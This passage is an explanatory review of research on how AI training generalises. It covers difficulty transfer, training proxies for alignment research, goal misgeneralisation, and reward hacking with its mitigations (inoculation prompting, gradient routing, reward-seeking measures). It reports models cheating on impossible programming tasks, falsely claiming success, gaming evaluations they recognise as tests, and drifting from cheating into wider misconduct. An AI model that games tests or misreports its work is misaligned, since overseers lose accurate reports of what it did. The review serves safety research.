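Hase and colleagues used six human measures of difficulty: school grade, expert ratings, the kind of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. A seventh measure was how unsure smaller language models were of the right answer. Accuracy generally fell as questions got harder by these measures, but the measures agreed poorly on which questions were hardest.

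Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty from models' answers alone. They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, with language models as the students. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

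Kordi and colleagues took results for more than 4,000 models on each of six sets of questions from a public leaderboard, then found the model abilities and question difficulties that best fitted those results. On this scale, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12 per cent chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 3.

These difficulties matched human measures of difficulty poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement about the order of the questions and 0 is none, the best match was 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics. The number of reasoning steps scored 0.49 on arithmetic word problems but −0.08 on competition mathematics.

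This mismatch may explain part of Hase and colleagues' success. If human and model difficulty barely agree, many questions that people find easy are hard for models, so "easy" examples cover much of the range that a model needs. That would help supervision, because human difficulty determines which answers people can check. But the experiment would then show less about how well a model can extend what it has learned to problems that are harder for the model itself.

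### Transfer across ten levels

Kordi and colleagues divided each set of questions into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest for models. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. They compared each trained model with the same model without this training.

The models gained most on groups close in difficulty to their training group. The gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than before training. For example, after training on the easiest group of MMLU-Pro, a broad examination, the largest model did well on neighbouring groups but quickly got worse from about the middle of the range upwards. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it made the largest model worse at the easy questions.

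The models gained almost nothing on school science questions at any distance. On arithmetic word problems, Qwen models generalised moderately well, while Llama models mostly didn't.

These findings don't contradict Hase and colleagues as directly as they seem to. Kordi and colleagues measured the gain over no training, not the share of hard training's gain that easy training achieves. If hard training also adds almost nothing, as the school science results suggest, a small gain from easy training can still be most of what hard training would give. Kordi and colleagues' models had also already learned to follow instructions, which left less for a few examples to draw out. The smallest question set had only about 76 questions per group, so differences of a few points there could be chance, although the overall pattern recurred in both model families.

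The training method may matter as well. Kordi and colleagues used supervised training, in which a model imitates correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) describes training Qwen models on 802 simpler cases of its tasks. Every method except supervised training improved performance on the harder cases, and group relative policy optimisation generalised best. Yet the gain was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, which suggests that a change of form can be a greater obstacle than additional steps.

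Rubik's Cube is a favourable case for transfer because a harder scramble needs more of the same moves. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on cubes scrambled with up to three rotations, and the model also solved some scrambled with four and five.

Designers who can supervise hard problems still have good reason to include them in training, as the earlier experiments with mixed difficulties suggest. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that when models learned from a stronger model's feedback on their own answers, training only on grade-school problems or only on extremely hard ones generally gave worse results than training on a varied mixture.

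### The problem with a training proxy

Bowkis and colleagues apply the question to AI agents that do alignment research. They distinguish the "true task", which is the one that matters, from a "training proxy", an easier task that can stand in for it during training. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations.

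An agent that does well on this proxy, by predicting the evaluation results accurately, may have learned what makes models behave as they do. It may not have if a dishonest model recognises the evaluations as tests and answers honestly only there. The agent can then score perfectly by predicting honest answers, without learning anything about how the model behaves elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that "the training proxy is no better than your alignment evaluations."

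This claim could be about what the agent learns or about what its designers can know. It seems too strong as a claim about learning, because school-level examples improved Llama-2's answers to college questions. An agent can therefore sometimes do better on a task than its supervision directly teaches. The claim about knowledge is harder to dispute. Hase and colleagues could measure the improvement only because they had the answers to the college questions. Without a way to evaluate the true task, designers can't tell whether an agent has learned to do it or only the proxy.

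Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to validate a proxy, one of which is to understand generalisation well enough to predict when it will succeed. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes the related suggestion of studying a system's behaviour and internal workings to learn how it generalises from tasks people evaluate well to tasks they evaluate poorly.

The other approach is to make the true task easier to evaluate, for example by breaking it into parts that people can judge or by having two AI systems debate the answer. Some parts may still be hard to judge, and combining the parts can introduce new errors. For example, ten experiments may each suggest that a system is safe, but they provide much less evidence than they seem to if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

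To test these ideas, Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and completed research too recent for a model to have seen in training. Researchers can withhold the answers during training and use them afterwards to check what transferred. This repeats the design of the 2024 experiments with more realistic tasks, but it still doesn't test transfer from tasks that experts can judge to tasks that no one can.

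*Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns about misleading safety assessments. In reply to the paper's online summary, one commenter expects people to notice that AI-generated research is unreliable and trust it less, so that millions of AI-generated papers might influence them only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. The comment doesn't offer a way to validate a proxy.

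Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, argues that people can check more than the paper implies. Engineers can list the situations that matter, measure how many a test has covered and keep looking for missing ones. In the honesty example, this might reveal that every evaluation took place in an obvious test setting. The commenter concedes that coverage can't show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment. They think the hardest cases are when a system changes its behaviour because someone is measuring it.

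### Transfer of ability and transfer of good conduct

Hase, Sun, Kordi and their colleagues measured ability, as the share of questions a model answered correctly or programs that passed their tests. So did the 2026 experiments on procedures, Rubik's Cube and learning from a stronger model. None measured whether good conduct, such as honesty about one's own failures, carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, mainly about whether agents can do research reliably. It applies even to agents that aren't deliberately sabotaging the work.

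A model's accuracy depends partly on whether it tends to give the answer it knows. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples may encourage a model to draw on an internal representation of what is true. If so, part of what transferred was a tendency to answer truthfully. But their questions gave the model no incentive to answer falsely, so the results don't show whether this tendency would persist if there were one.

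Hard tasks can create such an incentive, because an agent that can't do the work may still earn approval by pretending to have done it. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 per cent of the time.

An experiment on conduct would need a score other than accuracy, because a model could solve more of the hard problems than before and still admit fewer of its failures. Researchers could reward a model for admitting failure on easy problems, then give it hard problems whose answers are available to them but not to its usual checker. They would measure how often the model admits failure on the problems it gets wrong.

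## What becomes of undesirable behaviour once it is learned

An agent that learns an undesirable goal on the way to a desirable one may keep pursuing the undesirable one. In the lava grid, agents that had practised walking into lava still learned the goal commands, so the fourth premise of the original worry, that nothing later redirects the agent's learning towards desired goals, was false there. But learning a new goal doesn't necessarily remove an old skill or the tendency to use it unprompted, and Chan and colleagues didn't check whether the agents kept either.

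### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin.

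During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

"Run to the right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward couldn't teach the agent which one its designers meant. The agent learned to run to the right, which seems to be easier. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be common, because a substitute goal may depend on simpler features than the intended one or bring reward more often along the way.

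They also trained agents on different mixtures of levels. Agents trained with the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of levels went for it much more reliably in the test, and raising that percentage helped further. An agent that always ran right would have missed the coin in at most 2 per cent of those training levels, so a small loss of reward was enough to change what the agents learned. Even the agents that had only ever found the coin at the end missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they had apparently learned something about the coin as well as the direction.

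A little variety in training isn't always enough to stop undesirable behaviour. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, and the trained mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

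Another of their games shows how a useful step towards a goal can become a goal itself. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test the ratio was reversed, but the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its reward.

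An agent may also pursue several substitute goals instead of one. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a simple environment in which a command specified some goals but left others open. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no obvious reason for choosing one over another. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment can act like a hidden command.

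### Preferences that outlast a second goal

The coin agent trained on one task throughout. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained agents on one goal and then another, which is closer to practising lava before goals. The agents moved through 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, each step that didn't reach it gave −0.1, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps and had one goal object. Some mazes also contained a second object that gave no reward.

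Brown and Young trained 298 agents in one or two stages, using 190 different training histories. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first, if either. Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a single score, the scores correctly predicted an agent's favourite in about 90 per cent of the clear-cut pairs they had held back.

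Preferences learned in the first stage of training persisted after the second. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on red crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and left the preference for the new one weak. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses pursued red objects, but had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses.

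The agents' rewards usually dropped when the goal changed, then quickly recovered. The agents had evidently kept their skill at getting through a maze, along with their preference for the old goal.

### A formula for leftover preferences

Brown and Young explain these preferences with a small model of how training changes the value V that an agent gives each object. If an agent faces objects A and B, its chances of reaching A first, reaching B first, or reaching neither are proportional to e^V(A), e^V(B) and 1. Training on a goal g raises V(g) to a fixed level c. It also changes the value of every other object o, depending on how similar o is to the goal:

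new V(o) = old V(o) + (c − old V(g)) · K(o, g) / K(g, g)

Here K measures how similarly the agent's network treats two objects. According to the formula, the agent's preferences change only for objects that resemble the goal, so an old preference for something quite different barely changes. The agent no longer meets blue diamonds in the second stage, so it doesn't learn that they have become worthless.

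An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. With the numbers that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, c is about 1.43, and the two stages give these values:

| Feature | Before training | After blue diamonds | After red crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | −0.92 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Diamond | −0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Red | −1.11 | −1.16 | −0.12 |
| Cross | −0.27 | −0.58 | 1.55 |

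At the end of training, a red cross is worth 1.43 and a blue diamond is still worth 1.17. In a maze with both, the model predicts that the agent reaches the red cross first 50 per cent of the time and the blue diamond first 38 per cent of the time. For an agent trained only on red crosses, it predicts 78 per cent for the red cross and 3 per cent for the blue diamond.

The formula also explains why a feature shared by both training stages limits what the agent learns about a new one. An agent trained on red diamonds already gives a red cross some value because it is red, so it has less left to learn in the second stage. The value of the cross shape ends up at only 0.28, compared with 1.63 for an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

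Brown and Young compared this model with simpler ones using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from observed ones, where zero means a perfect match.

| Prediction based on | Error for all agents | Error for two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents only |
|---|---|---|
| All stages in order | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| All stages, ignoring order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
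| The last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Early training matters, since a model that leaves it out does much worse. The order of the stages matters less than one might expect, although it made a noticeable difference when the two goals shared a feature. The full model uses only 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. A model that fits a separate value for every object to each agent's choices has an error of 0.092, but it uses 7,152 fitted numbers and can't predict how a new agent will behave.

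The study covers one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages, and most training histories were run only once or a few times. Its rule of thumb that shape matters more than colour may not hold in other settings. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, and it then chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape.

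More importantly for the lava question, these agents received no commands, so they could not learn that the goal was sometimes blue diamonds and sometimes red crosses. An agent that practises "Reach red lava" can associate the behaviour with that command, so its training need not leave a general tendency to seek lava. The agent also practised reaching lava in grids that contained goal tiles, and its later practice was in grids that still contained lava, where it lost the reward if it walked into lava by mistake.

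### When cheating is the easier task

For language models, the easy undesired goal is often to get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely do this by writing the expected test results into a program, training on the test set or playing down problems in their work. Unlike walking into lava, this behaviour earns reward under the ordinary instruction.

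Hard tasks make this worse. Suppose a model tries to cheat in 2 per cent of its attempts, and cheating works 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how many of its rewarded attempts are cheats, depending on how often honest work succeeds.

| Success rate of honest attempts | Share of rewarded attempts that are cheats |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 50% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 0% | 100% |

On the easiest task, honest work also earns more reward per attempt, so training should make cheating rarer. The model can learn only from cheats on the impossible task. This is the most direct form of the original worry, except that more practice at the command makes the undesired behaviour more common.

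In the programming tests mentioned earlier, developers found that models cheat on impossible tasks. Those tests used finished models, so they don't show how much of the behaviour came from training on tasks that were too hard. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studies training directly, using four games that each contain a loophole, such as a flawed measure of success or a chance to tamper with the reward. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

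### From cheating to other misconduct

Work cited in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) suggests that learned cheating could also lead to deception, cyberattacks and sabotage of research.

In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters to imitate answers that game a measure of success. They then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to the training tasks, under prompts that requested the bad behaviour in slightly different words. The share of misaligned answers rose from 12 to 30 per cent for Qwen, but only from 11.8 to 12.7 per cent for Gemma, and it stayed at zero for OLMo.

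The misconduct clearly spread in one of the three models. The prompts invited bad behaviour, so two of the models gave some misaligned answers even before this training. The rates are therefore better evidence of how easily a user could bring out wider misconduct than of how often it would appear unasked.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting tries to keep a model from learning to cheat under ordinary instructions by adding an open request for the bad behaviour to the training examples that contain it. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) does this for a set of programs that pass their tests by cheating, adding an instruction to write code that works only on the given test case. People leave this instruction out when they use the finished model, and the hope is that it has learned to cheat only when told to.

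Africa and Holmes tested a version of this method on short programming problems. They trained some models on cheating programs paired with ordinary prompts. They trained others on cheating programs paired with a prompt that asked for them, along with clean examples paired with other prompts. The table shows how often each model wrote expected results into its programs for new problems.

| Model | Trained without a request, ordinary prompt | Trained with a request, ordinary prompt | Trained with a request, user asks for cheating |
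|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96% | 5% | 76% |
| Gemma | 99% | 5% | 80% |
| OLMo | 87% | 6% | 81% |

The models trained with a request kept the skill of cheating but lost most of the tendency to cheat. Qwen and OLMo became better at cheating on request, which they did only 32 and 40 per cent of the time before training. The clean examples probably contributed to the low rates in the middle column, along with the request.

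The knowledgeable teacher in the lava grid did something similar when it stored walks into lava under commands to walk into lava. Chan and colleagues designed this teacher to speed up learning, six years before inoculation prompting, so the comparison is retrospective. The teacher describes an accident after it happens, whereas an inoculation prompt can come before the model acts and may encourage it to cheat more during training.

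Still, the comparison suggests that in the lava grid, agents that learn about lava under lava commands should walk into it less often on "Reach red goal" than agents rewarded for lava under the goal command itself. The optimistic and pessimistic teachers don't test this prediction, because neither stores a walk into lava as a success at reaching a goal tile.

### Why a request might help

One explanation is that a request to behave badly leaves the model with less to learn. When a model is trained to imitate an example, how much it changes depends roughly on how unlikely it was to produce that example. A model that would cheat only 5 per cent of the time under an ordinary prompt has to change a great deal to imitate a cheating program, but hardly at all if a request already makes it cheat 90 per cent of the time. Wichers and colleagues therefore expect the prompts that most reliably produce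 the bad behaviour to work best, and suggest choosing prompts on that basis.

The programming results fit this idea only partly. Before training, Gemma cheated 97 per cent of the time when asked to, far more than the other two models, so it should have gained the most protection. Yet after training, all three models cheated on 5 or 6 per cent of problems under ordinary prompts. The clean examples may have brought every model down to a similar level.

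The wording of an inoculation prompt can matter in ways that are hard to foresee. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied models that became more widely misaligned after learning to write insecure code. Training prompts that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented the wider misalignment, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" were somewhat less effective. After they taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob." worked as an inoculation prompt for Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well.

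### What inoculation leaves behind

Inoculation doesn't work for every kind of behaviour. Africa and Holmes also tested sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem. Under ordinary prompts, inoculation reduced it from 30 to 18 per cent in Qwen but left it at about 15 per cent in OLMo. On a scale from 0 to 100, harassment in replies to arguments fell from 25 to 18 in Qwen but rose from 9 to 20 in OLMo.

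A more general objection is that anyone can still bring out the behaviour by asking for it. Africa and Holmes tested this with dangerous advice about sport, money and medicine, and with unpopular tastes in art. Wherever the test was informative, repeating the request used in training made 12 to 32 per cent of answers misaligned. Tan and colleagues found that even the innocent prompt "You write secure code" could bring out wider misalignment in models they had inoculated against insecure code, perhaps because it resembles the training prompt in form.

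Africa and Holmes also cite Wong and colleagues, who found that inoculation only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own examples. They also cite Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the benefit to training under any fixed prompt, whether or not it describes the behaviour. If that is right, some of the effect comes from the difference between the training prompt and the prompts people use later. Even so, Anthropic has used inoculation in some high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

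To stop users from triggering the bad behaviour by typing the request, Africa and Holmes replace the request with an invented token. They first teach the token's meaning to an otherwise unchanged model, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the behaviour. They then use the token as the training prompt and delete it before release. In the advice and art tests, typing the English request produced misaligned answers at most 8 per cent of the time. The method also worked for gaming a measure of success, but failed for sycophancy and harassment.

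The behaviour is still in the network, however. An attacker with access to the model's weights can search automatically for a string of text that has the same effect as the missing token. Strings found this way made Gemma give nearly as much bad advice as a model with an ordinary inoculation prompt would, and OLMo about half as much. The search didn't work for Qwen.

### Removing the behaviour

A designer who wants the model to have neither the tendency nor the skill has to remove what it learned. The obvious method is to detect cheating during training and penalise it, but no detector catches everything. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may learn to cheat in ways the detector misses, because those attempts still earn a reward.

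Their alternative, GRAFT, uses the detector to decide which parameters learn from an attempt, not to change the reward. Only a set of added parameters learns from flagged attempts, and the designers delete this set after training. Deleting it can also remove cheating that the detector missed, presumably because that cheating relies on much the same changes to the network as the cheating the detector caught.

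The accompanying paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), reports that this method reduced or stopped cheating in models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters while preserving their gains on the intended tasks. In a related experiment, a 32-billion-parameter model learned from larger models' attempts, including some in which they cheated, without learning to cheat.

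Deleting parameters can also remove useful abilities. In Africa and Holmes' programming tests, Gemma wrote correct code for 32 per cent of problems after GRAFT, compared with 67 per cent after ordinary inoculation with clean examples. The lava results suggest why undesirable behaviour and useful abilities may be hard to separate. If an agent uses the same steering ability to walk into lava and to walk to a goal tile, deleting the parameters that hold everything it learned from lava could remove part of that ability.

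### From a habit to a motive

A model that cheats at programming may have learned only a few programming tricks. Or it may also have learned to look for whatever earns a high score, which would affect its behaviour on tasks where it has never practised cheating. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes how both could develop together, since rewarding a behaviour improves the skill behind it and strengthens the motive that led to it.

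Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to measure the motive separately in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They used artificial documents to teach a model that its grader prefers one kind of behaviour and its users or developers prefer another. If the model shifts towards the grader's preference, it probably cares about the score for its own sake. The method separates two goals that training normally rewards together, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

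Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and later versions shifted further towards the grader's preference. They also tested gpt-oss-120b after training it to cheat. Apollo Research, which carried out the study with OpenAI, reports that the trained model's average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 per cent, up from 33 per cent for the unmodified model. Learning to cheat therefore strengthened a general preference for pleasing the grader.

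The result may not hold for every training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) repeated the test on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and found no such effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in both size and training, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that reward-seeking is far from certain, partly because of inoculation prompting. When the prompt openly asks the model to cheat, a model that simply follows instructions gets as much reward as one that seeks reward, so training is less likely to favour the reward-seeker.

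### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to explore when reward-seeking is likely to dominate. In each attempt at a task, the modelled agent either reasons about how to get a reward or uses an ordinary method specific to that task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice. The more successful approach becomes more common, and what the agent learns on one task can carry over to others.

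A simplified model shows how the number of tasks can matter. In it, the odds of reward-seeking grow exponentially at a rate equal to its lead in success rate over the ordinary method. Reward-seeking starts in 1 attempt out of 10,000 with a lead of 20 percentage points, which shrinks by about 5 per cent per unit of time as the ordinary method improves. By the time the lead has disappeared, the odds have grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, but reward-seeking is still rare, at about 0.5 per cent of attempts.

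Suppose the model trains on ten such tasks at once. Each task has its own ordinary method, which is no use on the others, but strengthening reward-seeking on one task also strengthens it on each of the others, by a fifth as much. The odds of reward-seeking then grow 2.8 times as fast (1 + 9 × 0.2) while its lead lasts, for a total factor of e^11.2, or about 73,000. The model ends up seeking reward in 88 per cent of attempts, although reward-seeking had the same small lead on every task.

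The conclusion depends on reward-seeking starting with an advantage and carrying over at least as well as the ordinary methods. Under those assumptions, the essay's simulations gave the same general result with tasks that differed in difficulty and similarity. One commenter objects that the essay's model leaves out the effort that reward-seeking takes. The extra reasoning may not be worthwhile if an agent still has to learn each task's ordinary method before it can benefit from thinking about the reward. Another commenter suspects that motives specific to a task may make the best strategies easier to find. General skills such as arithmetic also carry over well but aren't reward-seeking, so varied tasks could equally favour them.

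*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops this idea into a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper also tests the framework on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Spreading the same computation over more tasks gives each task fewer attempts, so the model gets less practice at each task's own method, while a strategy that works everywhere still benefits from all the training.

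In CoinRun, variety helped because a few misplaced coins were enough to make "run to the right" a worse strategy than "get the coin". Seeking reward is harder to expose this way because it can succeed in every environment the designers add. To make it fail during training, they would need tasks where the grader rewards something other than what a reward-seeking model predicts.
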